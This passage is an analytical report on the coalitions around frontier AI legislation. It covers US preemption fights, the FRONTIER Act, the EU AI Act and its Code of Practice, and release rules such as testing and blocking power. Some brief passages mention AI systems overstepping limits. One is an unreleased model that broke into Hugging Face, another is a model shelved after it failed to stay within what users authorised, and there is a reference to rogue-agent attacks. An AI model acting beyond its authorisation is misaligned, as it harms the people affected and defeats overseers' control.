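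The letter does not mention audits, incident reports or compute thresholds. Some signatories, such as Alex Bores and Doug Fiefia, had sponsored packages that included some of these measures, but others may have cared only about children's chatbots. Like the Senate vote, the letter shows that members of both parties oppose preemption, but it does not show that they support a package.

The dispute over preemption nevertheless meets the full test for a cross-cutting coalition. Three House Democrats and three House Republicans backed the draft, while 104 Democratic and 98 Republican state legislators opposed its central exchange. Whether a lawmaker serves in Congress or a state legislature may therefore predict their position on preemption better than party does, since preemption would shift power from state legislatures to Congress.

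### Which state laws the FRONTIER Act would leave

After this response, the sponsors split up the draft and put its safety provisions into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. The act's duties, including annual audits and 72-hour incident reports, would be permanent. Its preemption clause would also be permanent but would cover far fewer state laws than the draft's.

Section 9 of the bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in just three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification of how developers manage that risk, and reports of safety incidents. The table compares its likely effects with those of the June draft.

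| State law | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plans, audits and incident reports under SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 | Displaced for three years | Displaced permanently |
| California's training-data summaries | Displaced for three years | Probably survive |
| Rules protecting children who use chatbots | Uncertain | Survive |
| General civil rights and privacy laws | Survive | Survive |
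| Protection for whistleblowers under SB 53 | Uncertain | Probably survives |

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws the clause is meant to displace. California might still argue that the word "new" exempts SB 53 because it was already in force. The summary makes that argument weak, but Congress could avoid a lawsuit by stating whether existing laws survive.

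More seriously, preemption would apply to more companies than the federal duties do. The duties begin above 10^26 operations, while the preemption clause covers anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model. Suppose one of Alder's competitors trained a model with 5 × 10^25 operations. The FRONTIER Act would not require the competitor to publish a safety plan, and it would stop a state from requiring one. If federal officials later raised the compute threshold, more companies would have neither federal nor state duties. Congress could close this gap by limiting preemption to the developers the federal duties cover.

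States would keep a role in enforcement. Their attorneys general could choose to receive incident reports and could sue developers for violations. But if the US attorney general sued over the same violation, the state's case would have to wait. A state that wanted two audits a year could enforce only the federal requirement for one.

The narrower clause satisfied Public Knowledge but not Americans for Responsible Innovation. It probably also helped win over Bullock, who had called one-to-one preemption "a very reasonable compromise". But the July text also addressed another of his complaints by making clearer what would happen if verifiers found a model dangerous.

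### Trahan's federal floor

The revision Trahan outlined on 19 November 2026 would turn the July clause into floor preemption, so developers would have new federal duties and still face stricter state ones. That would remove much of what Obernolte gained from the original exchange, which may explain why he hasn't signed on.

It is also unclear who would decide whether a state law is "more protective", and how. SB 53's usual 15-day deadline for incident reports is clearly weaker than the federal 72 hours. But a state might require reports within 24 hours, and only when someone had been hurt. That law would have a stricter deadline but cover fewer incidents. If courts compared each provision separately, Alder might follow the state deadline for injuries and the federal one for everything else. If they compared whole laws, they would have to decide whether faster reporting matters more than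 covering more incidents.

At a panel in Washington on 1 December, Fiefia, Schruers and Butler agreed that AI needs more oversight. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Schruers wanted one harmonised set of rules and said preemption "for its own sake" was not the aim. Butler wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections and leave any direct conflicts to the courts.

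If federal law required everything that the strictest state required, Schruers and Butler might both be content at first, and Alder would have only one set of duties to follow. They would disagree again as soon as a state wanted more. Bullock made the same point about the June draft, arguing that it would do the most harm by preventing state laws from 2027 to 2029, when models might be more dangerous.

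Fiefia objected to the time limit in the June draft, telling the panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI". The July text would bind states for longer, though on fewer subjects. He thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states keep control of children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. The July bill divides the subjects in much the same way, but it would displace the safety plans and incident reports in his own Utah bill, which he intends to reintroduce.

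### What the Democratic victories change

In the November 2026 elections, Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. From January they can pass a federal floor through the House without Republican votes, and they will choose the committee chairs who schedule hearings. A moratorium without duties for developers would need Democratic support in both chambers.

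The FRONTIER Act's sponsors will have to reintroduce it unless it passes within weeks, because bills expire at the end of each two-year Congress. Saxena reported that Obernolte told an audience in September he hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December, but the bill was still in committee at the start of December.

Even with a majority, Democrats might not agree. Lieu and his fellow commission leaders rejected the June draft, while Sam Liccardo urged the House in September to "get Jay's legislation done". Lau and colleagues also report that some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a separate AI panel in a dispute over who would handle AI bills.

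Even a united Democratic Party would be four votes short of the 60 that most bills need in the Senate. Overriding a veto requires two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. If every member voted and no Democrat defected, an override would need up to 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. Many more than 11 Republican senators voted against the moratorium in 2025, but that vote did not require them to override a veto or impose audits.

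Trump has two likely reasons to veto a federal floor with audits. His administration wants uniform rules, and it has been sceptical of strict requirements for companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). He might sign a bill that gave developers more uniform rules, but some Democrats would then have to accept the kind of preemption they rejected in June.

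Without a federal law, states can keep passing their own, which suits Democrats who distrust preemption. Each new state package also gives developers more reason to bargain, because it makes a single national rulebook more valuable to them. They could instead wait and hope the courts strike down state laws. The Justice Department's task force will probably keep challenging those laws whatever the new majority does, because Trump can veto any repeal of his executive order.

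## Coalitions around the same measures in the European Union

The American disputes have taken place between two parties, under a president who can veto what Congress passes. The European Union has no such president, and when it adopted its AI Act in 2024, the European Parliament had seven political groups, none with a majority. National governments also had to approve the text in the Council. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, took part in the talks and now supervises the largest models. If similar coalitions formed in the EU around similar duties, then they don't depend on a two-party system.

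### What the AI Act requires of the largest models

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model, one that can do many different tasks, poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 total operations. Alder's model took twenty times that many. Pistillo and Villalobos note that the Commission can change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

The legal text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* gives Alder four duties. Alder must evaluate its model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. It must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and must protect the model and the computers it runs on from attack. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists lighter duties for all developers of general-purpose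 models, who must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content.

Under the EU's AI Act, systemic risk includes harm to public health and fundamental rights as well as catastrophes, and a single death can count as a serious incident. If Alder's chatbot had contributed to a teenager's suicide, Alder would probably have to report the death in Europe, where the voluntary code of practice allows ten days, but not under the FRONTIER Act. The AI Act also regulates "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring tools, so European groups concerned with discrimination had less reason than American ones to fear that a law about large models would leave discrimination unaddressed.

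### Outside evaluation is different from an audit

An outside evaluator tests the model itself and could find a danger that Alder's own pathogen test missed. A compliance audit, such as the yearly one in the FRONTIER Act, checks only whether Alder followed its plan.

The AI Act lets developers evaluate their own models, without outside evaluators. The voluntary code asks for outside evaluation, but CSIS describes two exceptions. A developer may skip it if the new model is similar to one already considered safe enough, or if the developer can't find qualified evaluators. Companies complained that even with these exceptions, the code went beyond the Act. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the code's working group on technical risk mitigation, answered that companies should not "grade their own homework".

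In 2023 the Spanish government, which was leading the Council's negotiations, proposed requiring developers of the most influential models to give approved outside auditors access to them, according to Stanford CRFM (2023), a university research centre that studies such models. The final Act has no such duty. California's legislature similarly removed audits from SB 53, so audit requirements seem vulnerable to removal in Europe as well.

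### The 2023 dispute over foundation models

The Commission drafted the Act before ChatGPT appeared, and the rules for large models came late. In June 2023 Parliament proposed binding duties for developers of foundation models, the large models on which other companies build their products. By the end of October negotiators seemed close to agreeing on two tiers of duties, with stricter ones for the most powerful models.

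France, Germany and Italy then objected in a joint paper, circulated on 18 November, which argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI rather than in the technology, as Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reported. They proposed a code of conduct under which developers would publish a technical sheet for each model, with its intended uses and the results of bias studies, and a European body would write guidelines. The three governments called this "mandatory self-regulation", although The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* describes commitments that would bind only the companies that signed up.

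The governments proposed no penalties at first and would have considered them only after repeated breaches and a study of what had gone wrong. One parliamentary official called the paper "a declaration of war", according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023).

Centrist and right-wing governments in three countries together made the same argument as Andreessen Horowitz, that the law should regulate use instead of development. Germany's chancellor was a Social Democrat, but his party's group in Parliament wanted the binding rules. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, was also a Social Democrat and came from Italy. Institution predicts these positions better than party or nationality does. Similarly, members of Congress and state legislators of the same party disagree about who should write the rules.

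### National champions

Mistral AI in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg were young companies that hoped to compete with the American laboratories. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which campaigns against corporate influence, describes how they lobbied the French and German governments. Aleph Alpha met German ministers and state secretaries twelve times between June and November 2023. In its lobbying papers, the company asked for rules on applications but not on models, and the German government adopted this position.

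Mistral's main lobbyist was Cédric O, France's former minister for digital affairs. As minister, he told a conference in 2022 that "we need more regulation". A year later he helped start an open letter in which 150 companies warned that the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness. The founder of Dust, another French start-up, wrote after a dinner with President Macron that he had proposed something one week and heard the state announce a policy based on it the next.

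These details show access to the governments and matching positions, and the founder's remark is fairly direct evidence of influence. They don't show that the governments would otherwise have supported binding rules. *Defining artificial intelligence as a policy problem* (Lemke, Trein and Varone, 2024) analysed 6,421 statements about AI by German politicians, officials, scientists and interest groups. Most speakers treated AI as a matter of technology and innovation, and consumer protection and civil rights received less attention. The statements predate the dispute over model rules, so they can't explain Germany's position in it, but they suggest that Aleph Alpha was addressing a government already inclined to see AI as an economic opportunity.

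Larger business groups took the same side. The main German and French industry federations, BDI and MEDEF, wrote to the negotiators to oppose the two tiers, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023). Digital trade associations pointed out in DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint statement* (2023) that only 8 per cent of European companies used AI, against a target of 75 per cent for 2030. That figure is a reason to make AI easier to adopt, but it has little bearing on duties for the few companies that train the largest models. DOT Europe's *AI Act* raises the more relevant objection that the proposed criteria for "high impact" models had no clear link to the risk of the finished product.

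### Small firms, rights groups and creators

Smaller technology companies wanted their largest suppliers regulated. In *Tiered based regulation of AI foundation models to support SME innovation*, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance asked for an outside body to check whether dominant providers' models met the rules. It feared that these providers would otherwise leave compliance to their customers. For example, a ten-person company that made medical software might have to test a model it bought from a dominant provider if nobody else had. The association wanted to judge dominance by business customers and end users as well as compute, and to spare European start-ups.

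Scientists and campaigners also criticised the three governments. A letter of 26 November from Atomium, a European science and democracy organisation, warned that companies regulating themselves might put profit before public safety. Davies (2023), in *The new EU AI Act is under threat from lobbyists*, also reports a YouGov poll of 1,000 people across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, conducted for the campaign group Control AI, in which more than two-thirds supported regulating foundation models. The poll shows that the three governments were not simply following public opinion, though few people probably had strong views on model tiers.

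The groups had different worries, as they do in the United States. The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* (2023) disputed the claim that regulating a model is like regulating an ingredient. OpenAI already charged for access to its models, so a model could be a product as well as a component. Amnesty International's *EU* (2023) called on the three governments to stop delaying the law, but focused mainly on facial recognition and the use of AI by police and migration authorities. A single law could include both groups' demands in different chapters, so both had an interest in passing it.

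Writers, musicians and photographers had a commercial interest in disclosure, because they wanted to know whether developers had trained models on their work. In October 2023, seventy French professional organisations asked their prime minister to support transparency duties, according to CEPIC's *Let's build a world-class AI that respects literary and artistic property rights* (2023). The following month, about fifteen European organisations asked the negotiators to go further and make companies prove that their training had complied with copyright and data protection law, according to Mangin's *AI Act, fifteen creative industry organisations want stricter provisions on system transparency*. French industry was therefore divided, because Mistral and the publishers wanted opposite things.

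### The compromise and the vote

The Commission proposed a text that kept the two tiers but weakened the duties, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). In December, after a 36-hour session, the negotiators agreed on binding duties in both tiers. Parliament had secured binding duties but given up most of the specific obligations it wanted, including checks on fundamental rights. Codes of practice, which the three governments preferred, became one way to comply with the law instead of a replacement for it.

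Mistral's head, Arthur Mensch, called the Act "perfectly manageable", and Aleph Alpha's head, Jonas Andrulis, welcomed improvements at the end of the negotiations. Corporate Europe Observatory noted that only GPT-4 was above the higher threshold at the time. Pistillo and Villalobos counted about twenty models above it by the end of 2024. A company that accepts a threshold because it is still too small to reach it may therefore soon face more duties.

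Corporate Europe Observatory regards the outcome as capture by industry. In *What Survives Legalisation?*, Lake (2026) suggests another reason why broad demands disappear: officials can more easily turn a request for a particular form of oversight into an enforceable duty than a general appeal to ethics or competitiveness. His master's thesis studies a consultation held in 2020, before anyone had proposed rules for foundation models, so it can't settle what happened in 2023. Fundamental-rights checks were also specific enough for Parliament to draft, so legal form alone is unlikely to explain their removal.

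Ambassadors from all the member governments approved the deal in February 2024. CISAC's *Artificial intelligence act* (2023) records that authors' societies applauded them. Parliament passed the Act on 13 March by 523 votes to 46. The table uses the roll call in HowTheyVote.eu's *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

| Political group | For | Against | Abstained | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
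| European People's Party (centre-right) | 153 | 1 | 4 | 97% |
| Socialists and Democrats (centre-left) | 129 | 0 | 1 | 99% |
| Renew Europe (liberal) | 80 | 2 | 7 | 90% |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | 58 | 6 | 0 | 91% |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | 38 | 8 | 13 | 64% |
| Identity and Democracy (far right) | 41 | 1 | 11 | 77% |
| The Left | 4 | 21 | 4 | 14% |
| Members outside any group | 20 | 7 | 9 | 56% |

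Support in the two largest groups, which sit on opposite sides of the centre, differed by about 2 percentage points. It was weaker on the right, where many members abstained, and weakest on the far left, which cast almost half of the votes against. The vote therefore fits poorly on a single left–right scale. The 2023 disagreement between countries had also mostly disappeared by the time of the vote, with 89 per cent of French and Italian members and 72 per cent of German members voting in favour.

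The vote doesn't measure support for the duties on AI models because it covered the entire Act, including limits on facial recognition and a ban on social scoring. A member of The Left could have wanted stricter duties for Alder and still voted no because they thought the Act allowed too much police surveillance. The negotiations of the previous autumn are better evidence of what each side wanted.

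### Who signed the Code of Practice

The Commission published the final code in July 2025. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to models with systemic risk. The safety chapter calls for a plan, tests, security and incident reports from Alder, much like those in the American packages. It also covers large-scale manipulation, which the American packages leave out.

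By August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had signed the whole code. Anthropic said the code advanced transparency and accountability, while Google warned that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe. xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright provisions an overreach. Meta did not sign any of it, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

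xAI's choice is surprising if safety duties are the most controversial part of a package. The company accepted those and rejected the chapter that creative organisations cared about most. American frontier bills contain no copyright duties, which removes one reason for a developer to refuse.

Signing the code is also weak evidence of support for it. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, developers that don't sign, such as Meta, have the same duties but must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. A developer might dislike half the code and still sign because that is easier than designing an alternative and waiting to learn whether the Commission considers it adequate.

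Civil society groups objected to the way the code was written. A report by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German group, concluded that large technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages from early on in the process", according to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants to water down ambitions*. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch organisation that investigates multinationals, puts spending by Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft on lobbying over EU technology rules at more than €35 million in 2025. But the companies did not get everything they wanted, since the final code kept outside evaluation, with exceptions, despite industry's objections.

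### Delay and enforcement in 2026

In July 2025, more than forty European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year pause of the Act, covering both the model duties and the rules for high-risk uses. A week later, Mistral nonetheless promised to sign the code.

The companies got half of what they asked for. The model duties took effect on schedule in August 2025. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, then postponed the rules for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). It also banned AI-generated sexual images of children and intimate images of adults who had not consented.

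American civil rights groups fear an outcome of this kind. Alder must already assess its model for systemic risk, while the Act's specific duties will not apply for another year or more to an employer whose hiring software rejects qualified applicants because of their ethnicity. General discrimination law still protects those applicants, but covering systemic risk and discrimination in one statute did not guarantee that the duties on both would take effect at the same time.

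The Omnibus may also have made the issue more partisan. Lobbying watchdogs found that Google, Microsoft and Meta had met far-right groups in Parliament more often before the Commission proposed the Omnibus, and the far right supported the Commission's plans to deregulate. Most of the far-right Identity and Democracy group had voted for the Act in 2024. Elections since then have changed Parliament's membership, which may explain part of the shift.

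On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the model duties. It can demand documents, and it can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If it finds a serious systemic risk, it can tell the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw the model from the European market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alder, 3 per cent would be $18 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million for a violation of SB 53. Alder doesn't need the Commission's approval before it releases a model. Developers also had a year in which the duties applied but the Commission couldn't fine them, which partly resembles what France, Germany and Italy had wanted.

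### Which divisions recur

Large and small companies disagree in both the United States and Europe, but a company's position depends less on its size than on what it does with models. American venture investors oppose rules on development in the name of start-ups. In Europe, Mistral, a start-up that trained its own models, also opposed such rules, while the association of small firms that mostly buy models wanted checks on the big suppliers. An American group representing small buyers might well side with the European association.

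Developers of open models ask for special treatment in both places. In 2023 the Mozilla Foundation proposed letting small companies and non-profits that release open models apply for waivers from some duties, since outsiders can inspect such models more easily. The final Act exempts free open-source models from the documentation duties (Hogan Lovells, *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*, 2024), but not from testing and incident reporting when they pose systemic risk. Publishing a model's weights doesn't reliably predict a company's position. Meta and Mistral had both done so for major models, but only Mistral signed the code.

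Governments in both the United States and the European Union also defend their own industries. The US government wants to stay ahead of China, while the French and German governments wanted to catch up with the United States. Both positions shift the debate from safety to the risk of losing to foreign competitors, which can persuade politicians of very different parties.

These parallels are not fully independent evidence, because many of the same people worked in both places. Bengio supported SB 1047 before he helped write the European code, and Rishi Bommasani worked on both the code and California's expert report. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic lobbied on both continents. CSIS reports that experts thought even committed European supporters of AI safety would have found SB 1047 too burdensome, so Europe was not simply ahead of California in regulating AI.

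Preemption is much less disputed in the European Union than in the United States. The AI Act applies directly in every member state, so in 2023 governments argued mostly over how strict the common rules should be, and little over whether each state could exceed them. France had to seek the rules it wanted in the Brussels negotiations, because it could not accept weak European duties and count on stricter French ones, as a Democrat in Congress might count on stricter laws in California.

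## What the coalitions can agree on about releasing models

Most frontier packages require Alder to disclose information about its models, but few would stop it from releasing one. A release rule sets a condition that a developer must meet before making a model available. Suppose Alder tests its new model and finds that the model can guide an untrained person through nearly every step of making a pathogen. The table shows what Alder could do next under four release rules.

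| Release rule | What Alder must do | Can Alder release the model after this result? |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Publish the test result | Yes |
| Outside testing | Let outsiders test the model before release | Yes, whatever they find |
| Risk limit | Judge whether the risk exceeds a limit set in law | Only if it judges the risk acceptable, and it may have to defend that judgement in court |
| Blocking power | Comply if the government forbids the release | Only if the government doesn't stop it |

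### Publishing test results

Publication has the broadest support. Anthropic, the safety groups and the legislatures of California, New York and Illinois have all backed some form of it, and OpenAI wants it in a national law. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2025), in *The State of State AI Law*, note that leading developers already published test results for many of their models, though inconsistently. A legal duty would therefore mostly require them to be more consistent.

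Some Republicans support it too. In June 2025 Sarah Lightner, a Republican in the Michigan House, introduced a bill that would require published safety plans and a yearly outside audit but would not restrict releases. Opponents include the White House, which helped stop Utah's package, and trade associations that objected to SB 53. Andreessen Horowitz would accept a short list of published facts about each model, but the list leaves out safety test results.

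Publication can also come too late for anyone to object before the model is released, since the FRONTIER Act would let Alder publish the pathogen result the same day.

### Early government access under the June order

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directed agencies to design a voluntary system for testing models before release. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of models' hacking ability to decide which are "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

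If Alder planned to give its model to partner banks on 1 March, the government could have access from 30 January. But 30 days is a maximum, so three days would also comply, and Alder could refuse altogether. The test covers only hacking, so a model whose only danger was its knowledge of pathogens would not qualify. Separate voluntary agreements partly fill this gap. Under them, CAISI already tests major developers' models for biological and other national security risks, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

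An earlier draft of the executive order allowed 90 days of access, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). A consultant quoted by PPC Land, a marketing trade site, says Trump delayed signing that draft after objections from industry and from David Sacks, his former AI adviser. This is one person's account, but the shorter period in the final order is consistent with it.

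Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the final order, as did the Democratic senator Mark Warner, though with some criticism, according to Fortune (2026). They gave up little by doing so, because the order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a compulsory licence or approval before release.

The system's secrecy soon caused a dispute. In a coalition letter of 9 September, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), advocates asked Trump to release the framework that agencies drew up under the order. People who agree that the government should see models early can still disagree about whether the terms should be public.

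### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would require federal testing of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its sponsors are Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. The Department of Energy would run the tests and could demand a model's code, training data and weights. A developer that refused could not release the model, and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day for any violation. Thirty days of fines would cost Alder at least $30 million, or 5 per cent of its annual revenue.

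The bill contains no safety criteria that a model must meet before release, although Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that it did. Alder would have to join the programme and hand over what the department requested. If the testers confirmed the pathogen result, they would give Alder a report on the risks, and Alder could still release the model. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Senator Hawley's office, describes the bill's purpose as transparency, which fits the text better than Nextgov's description.

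The department might still be able to delay a release in practice, because the bill sets no limit on how often officials can ask for more material, and Alder could not release its model while a request remained unanswered. The bill also gives the department 360 days to recommend a permanent oversight system, including licensing requirements. Opponents of licensing therefore have a reason to oppose the testing programme too, even though it would expire after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

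The bill defines deployment as giving access to a model outside the developer's custody, so a company could use an untested model internally. The model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased. The September letter to the Senate, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls for more examination before models are deployed "both internally and externally".

Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that after that summer's incidents, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote, writing that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough". Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, seems to have adopted the idea, since a draft bill from her office has sections with the same headings. But the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, warned against smothering American innovation with burdensome rules, and Trump called the idea of AI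 taking over the world a hoax.

OpenAI's June blueprint proposed a similar release rule, under which developers would have to let CAISI test models before release, but CAISI couldn't block them. Compulsory testing without a pass mark is therefore the most demanding release rule that a leading developer and senators from both parties have all proposed in some form. OpenAI may still oppose the Senate bill, which would let the Energy Department demand the company's model weights and training data.

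### The evaluator pledges and the White House accord

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, and that companies didn't need to wait for a law to act on safety.

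Evaluators of this kind could learn about Alder's pathogen test while the model was still in training, much earlier than an auditor who visits once a year would. The pledge gives them access to the company but doesn't let them decide whether to release a model.

Amodei also wanted governments to limit how fast AI develops. He ranked possible international agreements by difficulty and thought a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible. He thought it would be harder for the United States and its adversaries to agree to test models before release, and harder still to agree on a "speed limit" for models that improve themselves. His ranking matches a pattern in American politics, where rules are harder to agree on when they give developers less control over when they can proceed.

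On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers of control: each company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent board committee oversees the repairs. The accord names no common auditor or testing method.

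At a meeting with officials on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding". According to its text, it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. Even if Congress did so, Alder could release its model after the pathogen result, because the auditor would check whether Alder's controls worked rather than decide whether the model was safe to release.

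Companies sometimes hold models back without a law requiring it. In September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal safety tests in which the model did not reliably stay within what its users had authorised. OpenAI gave something up by doing this, so the decision is better evidence of concern about safety than signing an accord.

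OpenAI's decision to delay its own model is weak evidence about which laws it would accept. OpenAI chose the test, interpreted the result and can change its mind. A company may be willing to delay its own model but oppose letting an official do so, because the official might be more cautious or know less about the model. The decision also did not delay competitors.

### New York's bar on unreasonable risk

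New York tried to make this kind of judgement a legal duty. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a large model in New York if doing so created an "unreasonable" risk of a serious incident. Phillips-Robins and Singer put the threshold for such an incident at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in economic damage. The ban would have applied to companies that had spent at least $100 million in total on training AI models, so Alder would have needed to comply.

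The bill did not require an official to approve a release, so Alder would have made the first judgement itself. The state could have challenged that judgement afterwards and sought a fine, which would have given Alder a reason to think carefully about the pathogen result and probably to write down why it considered the risk acceptable.

The bill specified how large the harm had to be but not how likely. Suppose Alder estimated that its model had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of contributing to an attack that killed 100 people. Its lawyers might call that risk reasonable, and the attorney general might disagree. Researchers such as Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt that anyone can estimate such probabilities, have a stronger argument against this rule than against publication. A supporter could answer that courts already judge whether companies took reasonable care, without first agreeing on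 a number.

Governor Kathy Hochul and the legislature dropped the restriction on releases while negotiating the law she signed in December 2025. The most likely reason is that the final text followed SB 53, which had no such restriction. Michigan's bill had none either, so New York would have been alone in restricting releases.

### Government power to stop a release

Under a licensing system, a developer must wait for an official to approve its model, so a slow agency delays every release. A suspension power avoids these delays because the developer may release its model unless an official intervenes. The FRONTIER Act would create a suspension power over the very largest developers, and the European Commission can already restrict or withdraw a model.

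The Future of Life Institute (2024) asked Congress for audits, licences and assessment before release. The Trump allies who signed the Humans First letter in May 2026 also wanted government approval. In the September letter, the institute and nineteen other organisations asked for binding standards but did not mention licences. The institute may have wanted a text that more groups could sign, or the signatories may have assumed that an enforceable standard would let the government stop a model that failed it.

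Some businesses also want the government to be able to intervene. The Leadership Now Project (2026) describes itself as an organisation of centrist business leaders. Lau and colleagues reported that its November roadmap asked for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, along with compulsory incident reports and liability rules. A bank or manufacturer that uses AI has different interests from a developer. If a new model is delayed, the bank or manufacturer can usually keep using the previous one, but an attack by a rogue agent could disrupt its business.

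Most developers oppose licences, but they don't oppose every power to intervene. Altman lobbied against compulsory approval, while Anthropic's draft bill would let a judge block a model in an emergency. The White House ruled out licences in its June order, but the government can still stop a release by other means. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department's export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5.

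The table lists the main positions. Someone who supports one rule may also support a stricter one.

| Release rule | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Anthropic, OpenAI, safety groups, legislatures in three states | The White House in Utah; trade associations that opposed SB 53 |
| Outside testing, voluntary | The White House, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | Groups that object to its secrecy or want it to be compulsory |
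| Outside testing, compulsory | Hawley, Blumenthal; OpenAI in its June blueprint | Johnson and Trump, who resist new federal rules |
| Risk limit | Bores and the New York legislature in 2025 | Leading the Future |
| Blocking power | FRONTIER Act sponsors, Leadership Now, Humans First signatories; Anthropic, if a judge decides | Altman and the White House, on licences |

Republicans are divided over compulsory testing and the power to block releases. Developers accept more regulation than they did in 2024, but they care more about who decides as a rule comes closer to blocking a release.

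### A bargain between three groups

A group that dislikes one provision may still accept it in exchange for another. An invented legislature with 100 votes shows how this could work. Group N wants one national law, group B wants binding standards that states may exceed, and group O opposes rules for developers. The table shows how much each group values each provision.

| Provision | N (35 votes) | B (40 votes) | O (25 votes) |
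|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting and audits | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Full preemption | +2 | −3 | +3 |
| Power to block a release | −3 | +3 | −4 |

Each group adds up the values in a bill and votes yes if the total is above zero. A bill needs more than 50 votes to pass.

| Bill | N | B | O | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting and audits | +2 | +2 | −2 | 75 |
| Reporting, audits and blocking power | −1 | +5 | −6 | 40 |
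| Reporting, audits, blocking power and preemption | +1 | +2 | −3 | 75 |
| Reporting, audits and preemption | +4 | −1 | +1 | 60 |

Reporting and audits pass easily on their own. N withdraws its support if the law adds a power to block dangerous models, but supports it again if the law also preempts state rules. This combination looks like the obvious compromise, because B gets the blocking power and N gets a single national law.

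However, an amendment to remove the blocking power could undo this compromise. N would gain 3 points and O would gain 4, so the amendment would pass by 60 votes to 40. B would be left with preemption, which it had accepted in exchange for that power. To prevent this, the chamber's leaders would have to forbid amendments, or N would have to keep its promise by voting against its immediate interest.

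The compromise also leaves nobody better off than they would be with reporting and audits alone. N's total falls from +2 to +1, O's falls from −2 to −3, and B's stays at +2. B and N would do at least as well by passing only reporting and audits, which they agree on.

B must also consider who will hold the blocking power, because it is useful only if officials are willing to use it, whereas preemption would take effect at once. If B expected officials to use the power in only a third of the cases that justified it, B might value it at +1 instead of +3. The compromise would then be worth 2 − 3 + 1 = 0 to B, so B would no longer have a reason to vote for it.

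Now suppose an election gives B 55 votes, leaving N with 25 and O with 20, and O also gains a veto that nobody can override. A bill then needs both B's votes and O's consent. The only bills O would accept are preemption alone, worth +3 to it, and preemption with reporting and audits, worth +1. B values them at −3 and −1, so it rejects both. No combination passes, even though B has a majority and most members still want reporting and audits.

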